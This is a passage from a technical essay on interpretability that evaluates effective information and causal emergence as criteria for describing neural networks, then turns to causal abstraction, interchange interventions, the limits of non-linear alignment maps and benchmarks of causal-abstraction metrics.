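Both papers assume that the researcher knows the complete transition matrix. Jansma and Hoel also assume that the next state depends only on the present one, with no hidden influences. *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, by contrast, reports extracting large-scale processes directly from recordings of neural activity, but it uses a different measure of emergence.

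Even with a known matrix, there are soon too many partitions to check them all. The largest systems Jansma and Hoel analyse have 40 states, which can be partitioned in about 10³⁵ ways. For these they use a greedy search, which tries every way of merging two states, keeps the few mergers with the highest CP, and repeats. This search can miss scales that are reachable only through low-scoring mergers. Forty states is also very few for a neural network, since six on-off neurons together have 64 possible states.

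Hoel proposes a shortcut that avoids searching through partitions. It computes the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix preserves different patterns of variation among the states. It then discards the largest value and counts how many of the others are above their average. The shortcut finds one contribution in Hoel's test system with no intermediate structure and three in the one with some. On the system with seven noisy states, it finds one where the full method finds 877. One is arguably the better answer, but the two methods disagree, so the number of contributing scales is not yet a well-defined property of a system.

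### Several right levels

If many scales contribute, a researcher does not always have to choose between rival descriptions. For example, two incompatible groupings of the four-state system tied for the highest EI, and the method keeps both because each has a ΔCP of 0.17. A network might similarly have one description suited to its fine detail and another to its overall behaviour, as Hu and colleagues allow.

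The drawback is that researchers can no longer use the criterion to decide where to start. A list of 877 contributing scales barely narrows the search, and a larger contribution doesn't make a scale more useful for a particular question. In the system with two cycles, the two-state scale contributes 0.24, but someone who wants to predict the next state within a cycle needs the microscale.

The method also compares groupings of states, not sets of variables. If two sets of variables distinguish the same states, they define the same partition and have the same CP, even if only one is easy to interpret. Jansma and Hoel note that a transition matrix does not uniquely determine a system's mechanisms or elements. Hoel suggests using the revised theory to study the multiscale structure of deep networks, but CP cannot distinguish neurons from features when both preserve the whole state of a layer.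 It could compare them only where one description discards distinctions that the other keeps.

Other researchers have not reached a consensus that causal emergence spans many scales. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) argues that systems with local interactions have one natural scale, the intermediate scale at which EI peaks. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* still sets each macro variable to each of its states equally often, and Liu and Zhang still define causal emergence as a higher EI at the macro level.

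People also disagree about what a gain in CP means. In a comment on Hoel's October 2025 post in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, a reader asked how a scale's contribution can be irreducible when anyone can calculate it from the microscale. The reply compared the contribution to an XOR gate, which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Knowing one input doesn't help predict the output if the other is equally likely to be on or off, yet the gate isn't mysterious. The comparison is imperfect because a microscale description already contains everything in the macroscale one, whereas neither XOR input alone carries the information that both carry together.

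## Computing effective information for a neural network

Hoel's suggestion of applying causal emergence to deep networks rests partly on a 2020 study by Marrow, Michaud and Hoel. *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* measured how strongly each layer of a network affects the next, and found that effective information (EI) changed as small networks learned. The method shows what computing EI for a trained network requires, although the study scored layers and did not compare neurons with features.

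### Scoring the layers of a trained network

The method treats one layer as the cause and the next as the effect:

1. Set every neuron in the first layer to a random value, independently of the others and with equal probability across its range.
2. Use the network's weights to calculate the next layer's activations.
3. Divide each neuron's range into equal bins and record which bin each activation falls into.
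4. Repeat many times, then calculate the mutual information between the first layer's bins and the second layer's.

The random settings remove the correlations that ordinary inputs would create, so the mutual information reflects only the connections between the layers.

Marrow and colleagues used two kinds of network. One had layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons and sorted irises into three species. The other had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons and recognized handwritten digits from MNIST. To keep the calculation manageable, they shrank the digit images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and used only the digits 0 to 4. Each measurement used 10 million random settings.

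They first looked at a single connection between two neurons. Its EI rises with the weight up to a point and then falls. With a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the peak is at a weight of about 2.72. A much larger weight pushes almost every output close to 1, so the output carries little information about the input. The largest weights in a network therefore don't always have the strongest causal effect.

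For a whole layer, they split EI into two parts:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

Sensitivity is the sum of the EI of every connection, each measured in isolation. It replaces determinism, since a trained network has no noise. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus the layer's EI, and is interpreted as information lost because connections overlap.

This degeneracy differs from the coefficient defined earlier, and it can be high even when no information is lost. Suppose one on-off neuron feeds two neurons that each copy it. Each connection carries 1 bit, so sensitivity is 2 bits, but the layer's EI is only 1 bit. Degeneracy is therefore 1 bit, even though either copy is enough to recover the first neuron's state. To estimate how far a layer's neurons act jointly, Marrow and colleagues subtract the total mutual information of the individual pairs from EI. They read a negative result as a sign of noisy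 joint effects, but the two copies give −1 bit without any noise.

During training, EI changed most when the network's error was falling fastest. It stayed roughly flat later, when the networks were overfitting (improving on the training data but not on new data). In many layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy followed. The layers of the digit network also diverged from one another more than those of the iris network, which had an easier task. When Marrow and colleagues gave the digit network five hidden layers, more than it needed, the sensitivity and degeneracy of all five barely changed.

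These results show that EI responds to learning, but many other summaries of the weights would show the same pattern. A layer's EI depends only on its weights once the bins are fixed, and the weights generally change most while the error is falling fastest. The result for redundant layers is more interesting because it suggests that EI could help locate layers that do little, but it comes from very small networks, with three training runs for each condition.

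The study takes neurons as its units and never groups their states, so it cannot show whether features would have higher EI than neurons. No later study appears to have compared the EI of a layer's neurons with that of its learned features. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) does use information theory to find groups of neurons that work together in networks trained on modular arithmetic, but it measures the synergy and redundancy between neurons instead of EI.

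*Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the nearest comparison between levels. It estimates the mutual information between successive blocks of a language model, once for a whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and once for single tokens fed in alone. Its measure of emergence is the first estimate minus the average of the second. One test uses lists of four different countries chosen from 25. Specifying one of the 303,600 possible lists takes 18.2 bits, while specifying a single country takes only 4.6. A sequence can therefore score higher just because there are more possible sequences than single tokens. The two levels also use different inputs, so they aren't two descriptions of the same activations.

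### Three neurons and one feature

A toy network shows what comparing neurons with a feature would involve. Three on-off neurons feed three more, each of which turns on only if all of the first three were on. Seven of the eight input states therefore lead to 000, and the eighth, 111, leads to 111. This is Aaronson's version of the eight-state system, written as a network layer.

If we describe the layer by all three neurons and set each of their eight states equally often, the output is 111 one time in eight. The layer is deterministic, so its EI is the entropy of the output, which is 0.54 bits, as in the eight-state system.

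We can also compute EI for a single neuron and its successor while setting the other two neurons at random. If the neuron is off, its successor is always off. If the neuron is on, its successor is on one time in four, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. EI is 0.54 − 0.81/2, or about 0.14 bits.

We can also compute EI for the feature "all three on". Setting it to "on" means setting the state to 111, and setting it to "off" means choosing one of the other seven states at random. The feature in the second layer always matches the feature in the first, so EI is 1 bit. A researcher choosing by EI would prefer the feature, which seems right because the next layer responds only to that feature.

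But suppose the feature is on in only 1% of real inputs. The table compares the two cases. Its entry for a single neuron in real use assumes that the three neurons turn on independently of each other.

| Description | Information under equal-probability interventions (bits) | Information in real use (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All three neurons | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| One neuron and its successor | 0.14 | 0.02 |
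| The feature "all three on" | 1 | 0.08 |

In real use, the feature carries exactly as much information as the full state. It is still a shorter description, but it no longer has a causal advantage.

This gap is larger for the features that interpretability researchers look for than for most variables, because those features are usually sparse. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to find such features. Equal-probability interventions turn the feature on half the time, 50 times as often as real inputs do. If it were on once in 10,000 inputs, it would carry about 0.0015 bits in real use, but its EI would still be 1 bit. A variable such as "brighter than the median picture" has no such gap because real inputs already turn it on half the time.

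A rare feature can still matter, and we can capture this without treating it as common. If we use the real frequencies, the effect information of the "on" state is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, because turning the feature on makes a rare output certain. The neuron state 111 has the same effect information, so this does not favour the feature over the neurons either.

EI can also miss a feature entirely. Suppose each of the second three neurons instead turns on if an odd number of the first three were on. No single neuron carries any information about its successor, and the feature "an odd number are on" determines everything the layer does. Yet the feature and the full neuron state both score 1 bit, so there is no causal emergence. The feature "all three on" scored higher than the full neuron state because it is true in only one of the eight states, whereas an odd number are on in half of them.

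### What EI selects in a deterministic layer

These examples follow from a general result. Suppose a layer has n possible input states and k different outputs, and that nᵢ of the input states lead to output i. Each row of the transition matrix then contains a single 1 and has no entropy, so

EI = H(mean row) = Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) log₂(n/nᵢ)

Determinism is already at its maximum of 1, so a coarser description can increase effective information only by reducing degeneracy. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which two states lead to the same state with certainty and grouping them lowers degeneracy.

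If we keep the description of the outputs fixed, we can also find the best grouping of the inputs without a search. Let U be the group that the experimenter sets and Y the output. For any grouping,

EI = H(Y) − H(Y|U) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k

Grouping together all the inputs that have the same output reaches this limit. There are then k groups, each leads to its own output with certainty, and the experimenter sets them equally often. Some other groupings may tie with this one, but only by splitting its groups further. The largest possible gain is therefore

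log₂ k − H(mean row)

The term log₂ k is also the layer's channel capacity, so the best grouping reaches the ceiling on causal emergence derived earlier. The gain is positive whenever some outputs have more input states than others, as these cases show:

| Layer | Different outputs | EI of all input states (bits) | EI after grouping by output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three neurons, each copied | 8 | 3 | 3 |
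| Three neurons, parity | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Three neurons, "all on" | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| One ReLU, inputs −3 to 4 in whole steps | 5 | 2 | 2.32 |

In the ReLU example, the inputs −3, −2, −1 and 0 all give 0, so the best description merges them into "off" and keeps the other four inputs separate. This is a sensible summary of what a ReLU does.

The grouping EI selects here never merges inputs with different effects, so it avoids the ambiguous interventions described earlier. But Eberhardt and Lee's rule of merging only states with the same effects gives the same grouping without an intervention distribution, so EI adds little.

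The grouping also describes the layer's function, which may not match any human concept. For example, if the effect is the activation of InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars, the best grouping puts some states produced by cats together with some produced by cars, because they activate the neuron equally. This grouping describes the neuron's inputs accurately but is just as polysemantic as the neuron. To separate cats from cars, a researcher has to choose a different effect, such as the activations of a later layer that responds differently to them.

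### Layers that keep every state distinct

If a layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, then k equals n and no grouping can raise its EI. Real networks therefore have room for causal emergence only if their layers merge states, as layers with ReLUs often do. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to rule out causal emergence in language models.

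They consider decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. They prove that two different prompts almost surely lead to different activation vectors at the last token, which is the vector the model uses for its prediction. The proof has three steps:

1. The distance between the vectors for two prompts is a very smooth (analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that random weights have no chance of landing in it.
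2. For any two prompts, there are weights that give them different vectors, which rules out the first possibility.
3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move randomly initialized weights into the thin set in any finite number of steps, except with probability zero.

They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. However, the theorem assumes smooth activation functions, so it does not cover networks with ReLUs such as InceptionV1. Two prompts can also share a vector if someone rounds the model's numbers to a few digits or gives two tokens identical embeddings.

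Suppose we take prompts as causes and the exact vector at the last token as the effect. Each prompt produces a different vector, so degeneracy is zero and no grouping of prompts can raise EI. The same holds between layers if we allow only the states that prompts produce, because at every layer, each prompt produces different activations across the token positions taken together.

The theorem does not guarantee that a layer keeps all possible activation vectors distinct. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the parts of a transformer are not injective over all possible vectors, and that language models are invertible only when restricted to real inputs. For example, the common normalization step LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average from each of its coordinates, so adding 5 to every coordinate does not change the result. An experimenter who sets activations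 at random will find this kind of degeneracy, and grouping states can then raise EI. So in a language model that meets the theorem's assumptions, any causal emergence between exactly described layers comes from activations that no prompt produces.

The result also affects Chen and colleagues' measure. If a model keeps every list of countries distinct, the exact mutual information between two successive blocks is 18.2 bits for lists and 4.6 bits for single countries in every block after the first. The difference is 13.6 bits regardless of the model's ability, even if its weights are random. Chen and colleagues found that their measure rises with model size, so the increase must come from the way they estimate mutual information or from the limited precision of the models' numbers. Such estimates may still measure something useful, such as how easily a small network can match one block's activations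 with the next, but this differs from the quantity in the definition.

A coarser effect, such as the most likely next token, makes emergence possible again. But the choice of effect then determines most of the answer before anyone calculates EI, as it does with the labels of an image classifier.

### Bins, ranges and assumed noise

Activations are continuous, so an exact calculation for an injective layer would give an infinite EI. Marrow and colleagues reply that EI is finite for any finite number of bins and appears to converge with enough bins and samples. This holds for the sum over pairs of neurons, which they test in their preprint on a layer of 30 neurons feeding 30 others. For any one input and output in such a layer, the other 29 inputs act as noise and limit how much information the pair can share.

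The full EI of a layer has no such limit if the layer is injective. A neuron that exactly copies another has an EI of 3 bits with eight bins and 6 bits with 64, and each doubling of the number of bins adds a bit. Marrow and colleagues recommend keeping the bins fixed, which still allows fair comparisons of one layer at different stages of training. Comparing neurons with features is harder because they are different quantities with different ranges, and no choice of bins is clearly fair to both.

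Bins can also favour one set of directions over another. Suppose a layer rotates a pair of activations by 45 degrees, and we record only whether each number is positive or negative. With the inputs set at random, the two input signs determine one output sign and leave the other completely uncertain, so EI is 1 bit. If we describe the outputs along the rotated directions, each output sign matches one input sign and EI is 2 bits. This preference might be useful, since it gives a higher score to directions that each depend on one input. But the layer loses no information under either description, so the extra bit comes entirely from the bins.

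The number of states is another obstacle. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has 262,144 states. The preprint reports that the full EI levels off by 10 million samples only in layers up to six neurons wide. The digit network's 25 inputs have about 4 × 10²² states at the same resolution, so hardly any state would appear twice in 10 million samples. Without repeats, it is impossible to tell from the sample whether one binned input leads to different outputs. EI values for that layer are therefore less trustworthy than those for the smaller ones. The researchers could extrapolate the sum over pairs from two million samples, but they had no similar method for the full EI. A layer of 512 neurons would have far too many states to sample adequately, even with two bins per neuron.

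Zhang and Liu avoid bins by treating a network's output as its calculated value plus Gaussian noise. For a network with n inputs and n outputs, the earlier formula for a single variable becomes approximately

EI ≈ n ln(L / √(2πe)) + average of ln|det J| − Σ ln σᵢ

in nats. L is again the width of the range for each input, and J is the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. The σᵢ are the sizes of the noise in each output. Zhang and Liu estimate them from the network's prediction errors, which makes sense when the network is a model of some noisy system. When the network itself is what we want to understand, there is no such noise, and someone has to make up a value. Halving it adds 1 bit for every output.

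Doubling the range L also adds 1 bit per input, or 512 bits for a layer of 512 neurons. A ReLU neuron's activation has no upper limit, so the network doesn't determine L. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports that L always dominates the result and that EI grew with the number of dimensions, so the finest description tended to have the highest EI because it had the most dimensions. In the Neural Information Squeezer, Zhang and Liu therefore divide EI by the number of dimensions. This cancels L when two descriptions use the same range, but it tends to favour small descriptions, as discussed earlier.

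The formula is also a poor fit for the comparison we want. If one ReLU neuron in a layer is off, small changes in the inputs don't affect it, so the determinant of J is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. In a wide layer, random settings of the inputs almost always turn off at least one neuron. If the causes are 4,096 features and the effects are 512 neurons, J isn't square, so it has no determinant.

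### Activations that never occur

Marrow and colleagues think the random settings are an advantage because they sample a layer's possible inputs without bias, so EI reflects how the network handles data unlike its training data. That would be valuable, since a good explanation should also hold for new inputs.

But unfamiliar data still passes through the earlier layers, which cannot produce most combinations of activations. A photograph of an animal that InceptionV1 has never seen will not set each neuron in a middle layer independently of the others. The random settings therefore mainly test how a layer responds to activations that no photograph would cause. The layer could respond very differently to those activations without changing anything the network does.

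The mismatch is especially large for features spread over many neurons. In a real input, a few features may account for most of the activation vector. Suppose we instead set 512 neurons independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The vector's length is then about 13, but its component along any one direction is typically only about 0.6. For one feature to make up half of the vector's squared length, its component would have to be about 9.2, which is 16 standard deviations from the average. Ten million random settings would almost certainly never include such a strong example of the feature, so the EI of the neurons would reflect very little of what the feature does.

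Setting the features at random instead of the neurons would fix this but create a similar problem. An SAE's features are sparse, and many are alternatives to each other, such as features for different languages. Turning on each of 4,096 features with probability one half would activate about 2,048 at once, far more than any ordinary input does. The experimenter could limit the number of active features to match real data, but then the intervention distribution would depend on the data, and EI was supposed to avoid that.

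### Why a sparse autoencoder is not a coarse-graining

Even with unlimited computing power, comparing neurons with a full SAE dictionary would not be a comparison between a fine description and a coarse one. A coarse-graining merges states, whereas an SAE turns each activation vector into a longer list of numbers. In the form given by *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the list is

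f = φ(W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation vector, W is a table of weights, b and c are fixed offsets, and φ sets most of the results to zero. Each vector therefore has exactly one list of feature activations. If the SAE rebuilds every vector perfectly from its list, no two vectors share a list, so the features distinguish the same states as the neurons. For a finite set of states, EI then gives the features and the neurons the same score, as CP does.

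Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so they may merge some vectors, which makes them slightly coarse-grained. This merging comes from reconstruction error, which researchers try to reduce, so a better SAE is closer to having no coarse-graining.

If we treat the features as variables that an experimenter can set freely, the relation even reverses. In the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, the feature directions are 120 degrees apart. Three on-off features have eight combinations, but these produce only seven different activation vectors, because the three directions cancel when all the features are on, which gives the same vector as when all are off. Setting the eight combinations equally often gives an EI of 2.75 bits. Merging those two combinations into one macrostate, "either no features or all of them", raises it to log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. This macrostate is correct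 about the layer's function, but it is a poor description for anyone studying the network, since real inputs often have no active features and almost never have all three.

A subset of an SAE's features can define a coarse-graining. If a researcher records only whether one feature is on, all activation vectors fall into two groups, as they did for "all three on" in the toy network. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* studies the effects of selected features by subtracting their contributions from activations on real text, which leaves the other features unchanged. To compute EI, a researcher would instead have to set the feature to "on" or "off" and pick a vector at random from all those that match. The score would then depend on thousands of features that the description leaves out.

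## Causal abstraction as a test of a higher-level description

Effective information (EI) ranks descriptions by how strong their causal relations are. Causal abstraction tests whether a description is accurate, regardless of the strength of those relations. A higher-level description passes if interventions on its variables have the same results as the matching interventions inside the network.

EI and causal abstraction give different results for the parity layer from the previous section. The feature "an odd number of neurons are on" has the same EI as the full neuron state, so EI gives no reason to describe the layer by that feature. Under causal abstraction, the feature is a valid description because all the neuron states with an odd number on have the same effect.

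A researcher proposes a simple algorithm that a network might be running, then does experiments on the network that can show the proposal is wrong. *Causal Abstraction* presents this as a safeguard against plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

### The consistency condition

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers write both as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, link the two models with a pair of translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

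τ(result of running the network after i) = result of running the algorithm after ω(i)

If an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Dynamical consistency is a similar condition for the state of a whole system, but causal abstraction also covers interventions on single variables in the middle of a computation.

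The test depends on the alignment map, a function from the network's internal states to the values of the higher-level variable they realize. Without this map, we can't tell which change to the network matches a given change to the algorithm.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

Psychologists test children and animals on a task with two pairs of pictures. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm for the task takes four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄, and computes two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

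Geiger and colleagues give a small network that does the same task. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

ReLU(A₁ − A₂), ReLU(A₂ − A₁), ReLU(A₃ − A₄), ReLU(A₄ − A₃)

If the first pair of inputs matches, the first two neurons are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. The other two neurons do the same for the second pair. Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the last two. After a second hidden layer, the output is

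y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive.

The proposed alignment map reads B₁ from the first two neurons, as 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, and reads B₂ from the last two in the same way. To test it, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 1, 1, 0. The first hidden layer is 0, 0, 1, 0 and y is 0.01, so the answer is "no".
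2. Run it on a source input, 1, 0, 1, 1. The first hidden layer is 1, 0, 0, 0.
3. Run the base input again, but set the first two neurons to their values from the source run. The layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so a and b are both 1, y is 0 and the answer changes to "yes".
4. Run the algorithm on the base input with B₁ set to its source value, 0. B₂ is also 0, so the algorithm's answer is "yes" too.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source. The alignment of B₁ with the first two neurons passes in all 256.

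Now suppose a researcher aligns B₁ with the first neuron alone. That neuron detects a mismatch when A₁ is 1 and A₂ is 0, but not when A₁ is 0 and A₂ is 1. This alignment passes 176 of the 256 tests, an IIA of 69%, where guessing would give 50%. An alignment that is only partly right can therefore score well above chance.

*Causal Abstraction* breaks this kind of simplification into three operations: leaving out variables, merging variables and merging values. The example leaves out the second hidden layer, merges two neurons into B₁, and merges the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the single value "different". Both states have the same effect on the output, so an intervention on B₁ is unambiguous.

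### Changing coordinates before merging

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier study of a network trained on the same task, in which researchers could not align B₁ and B₂ with any sets of neurons. The researchers succeeded after they rotated the activation space and aligned the variables with directions instead of neurons.

Before any merging, the theory allows a step called translation, which describes a layer in new coordinates without losing information. This step makes causal abstraction better suited than EI to comparing neurons with features. Whether a hypothesis passes can depend on the choice of coordinates, because the coordinates determine which parts of the network's state an experimenter can change separately.

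Researchers usually find the coordinates with a method called distributed alignment search. They decide how many coordinates each variable of the algorithm gets, then train the map by gradient descent to make the network's answers after interchange interventions match the algorithm's. They then measure IIA on new pairs of inputs. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction also permits nonlinear ones, and allowing them has major consequences.

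### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume the following:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
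3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on every ordinary input.

The second assumption is injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for a wide class of language models. Sutter and colleagues proved a version for transformers with random weights. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

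The theorem holds because the map can act as a lookup table. If a layer's activations identify the input, they also determine every value the algorithm would compute from that input. In the matching task, the map could rewrite each activation vector as two entries, one for the value of B₁ and one that encodes the whole input. Suppose an interchange intervention changes B₁ to 0 but keeps the code for 1, 1, 1, 0. No real input produces this combination, because the first pair in 1, 1, 1, 0 matches, which makes B₁ equal 1. Whoever builds the map can therefore assign the combination to an unused activation vector that makes the network answer "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Doing this for every combination gives an IIA of 100%.

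The same trick works for any other algorithm that solves the task, because it doesn't depend on how the network computes its answers. The map computes B₁ and selects the output that should follow from changing B₁. The full proof builds such a map layer by layer so that it also handles interventions in several layers at once.

### Experiments with powerful maps

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The simplest used neurons as they are, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated non-linear functions.

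The first experiment used a version of the matching task in which each item is a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned it with over 99% accuracy. Under linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm with two intermediate variables fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer kept B₁ and B₂ in an accessible form there. Under non-linear maps, IIA was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the variables. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even on an untrained network with random weights.

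The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In each prompt, two people find a mango and one of them gives it to somebody, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable for whether the giver is the person named first. Only the two larger models learn this task, yet a non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because the untrained models don't solve the task.

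The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while a powerful non-linear map scored close to 100% throughout. A researcher with only the non-linear result could not tell whether or when the model had learned anything.

However, the maps did not work for every algorithm. For the first network, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first item and does all the comparisons later. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit this algorithm with over 99% accuracy on 1,000 training examples, but never exceeded 55% on 1.28 million. They attribute this to the map's limited capacity.

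The most informative check used different names for training and testing the map. On the untrained language model, even complex maps failed this check. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored reasonably high. This is good evidence that the perfect score on the untrained model depended on names the map had already seen. Ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this, because the original test sentences were already new but reused names from training. A useful test of an alignment map therefore needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in some important way.

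### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues argue that the test becomes uninformative if researchers allow any non-linear map, but may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly if they allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues accept that a claim about what a network implements is always relative to a class of permitted maps. Their definition doesn't specify this class, so researchers have to justify their choice.

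One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments shows what a restriction can achieve. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm first checks whether pairs one and two both match and whether pairs two and three both match. Another first checks whether pair two matches and whether either of the other pairs does. The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate variables differ.

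Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to use had nearly perfect IIA in the relevant layers, while the other algorithm scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost vanished. Linear maps therefore identified the right algorithm in a case where the answer was known. However, the test was easy for them because training had placed the variables on fixed sets of neurons, and it does not show that networks arrange variables this way without such training.

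A better reason for the restriction is that it reflects how networks use their activations. Each neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the current activations, so it can read a variable stored along a direction in one step. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar heuristic in neuroscience, where researchers consider information readily usable if a linear function can extract it. A lookup table fails this standard, since the network may be unable to read what the table extracts.

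Studies have found linear variables in language models for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. Because these studies assumed linearity, they show that linear maps often work but don't rule out non-linear variables. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do have non-linear variables. They store each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's length, so the same direction can represent a symbol at several positions.

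Superposition is another difficulty for a rule that allows only linear maps. An invertible linear map turns n neurons into n coordinates, and the test requires different variables to use different coordinates. In the earlier example, a layer stores "dog" and "car" as the positive and negative parts of one number. No linear map can give these two features separate coordinates, although the next layer processes them separately. Linear alignment would therefore miss the kind of arrangement that leads researchers to use features instead of neurons.

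Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues describe a dispute over experiments in which changing a direction altered a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended variable. Defenders of the method replied that this depends on how the experiments are evaluated and how causation is defined. In some of Sutter and colleagues' own tests, linear maps scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

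Even a simple, lossless change of coordinates can produce odd interventions. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the matching task that computes B₁ and the final answer directly from the inputs, and never computes B₂. One can recover B₂ by comparing B₁ with the answer, so a translation turns this circuit into the original algorithm. But setting B₁ to 0 in the translated version also requires replacing the circuit's rule for computing the answer with one that uses only the second pair. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

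Their answer depends on what the explanation is for. Explanations of this kind usually treat an internal state as representing some property. On their account, a state does this only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. A network might treat two different items as the same and so give a wrong answer. An algorithm that included this error would match the network better, but then nothing would count as a mistake. They therefore allow that a simpler, slightly less accurate abstraction may explain more, and suggest judging such choices by how well an explanation generalizes and predicts. This standard is sensible, and the experiment with new names shows how to apply it, but it means that matching interventions is no longer the only criterion.

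### A benchmark with known explanations

These tests are hard to judge on trained networks because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore assembled ten simulated systems with accepted explanations. These include a gas of 128 particles that roughly obeys the ideal gas law, populations of predators and prey, an adding circuit, a gene network, a processor and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, the researchers wrote the alignment map by hand and made false explanations by changing the accepted explanation, the map or the system. For example, one false explanation of the adding circuit replaces an XOR gate with an OR gate.

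They then compared more than thirty metrics. Observational metrics check whether an explanation reproduces a system's outputs, and functional metrics check whether the two respond the same way to changes in the inputs. Information-theoretic and representational metrics measure what information the internal states contain. Causal metrics compare the results of interventions. The causal abstraction metrics separated true from false explanations most reliably and applied to the most systems.

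Observational metrics failed to rule out incorrect explanations because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Information-theoretic metrics gave high error scores even to correct explanations, because they depend on details of the input distribution that are unrelated to causal consistency. They also measure which information is present rather than how the system uses it.

Méloux and colleagues do not include EI among the metrics they describe, so their benchmark is not direct evidence against it. The closest metric is the causal information bottleneck, which gives higher scores to descriptions that compress the input while keeping information about the output, measured under interventions. It performed poorly on valid explanations. That result may not apply to EI, because the causal information bottleneck compares a proposed explanation with a system, while EI scores a transition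 matrix.

### The Causal Abstraction Error and six hidden mistakes

Méloux and colleagues also propose a new metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). For each sampled intervention, it measures the distance between what the explanation predicts and what the system does, after translating the system's state into the explanation's variables:

CAE = average of D(predicted values, translated actual values)

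Here D is a distance measure, such as squared error. A CAE of zero means the explanation was right about every sampled intervention. Unlike IIA, CAE can check intermediate variables as well as the final output, and it can set a variable to values that no ordinary input produces.

The metric also tests the variables that the explanation leaves out. An account of a circuit usually covers a small part of the network and treats the rest as irrelevant to the behaviour. This irrelevance is also a causal claim, so the metric adds noise to the omitted variables and checks whether the results stay the same.

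Six controlled experiments show why these details matter. Each contains a mistake that is invisible in normal operation or appears only under particular interventions.

| Mistake in the explanation | IIA | CAE without omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Leaves out a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
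| Gives an intermediate variable the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
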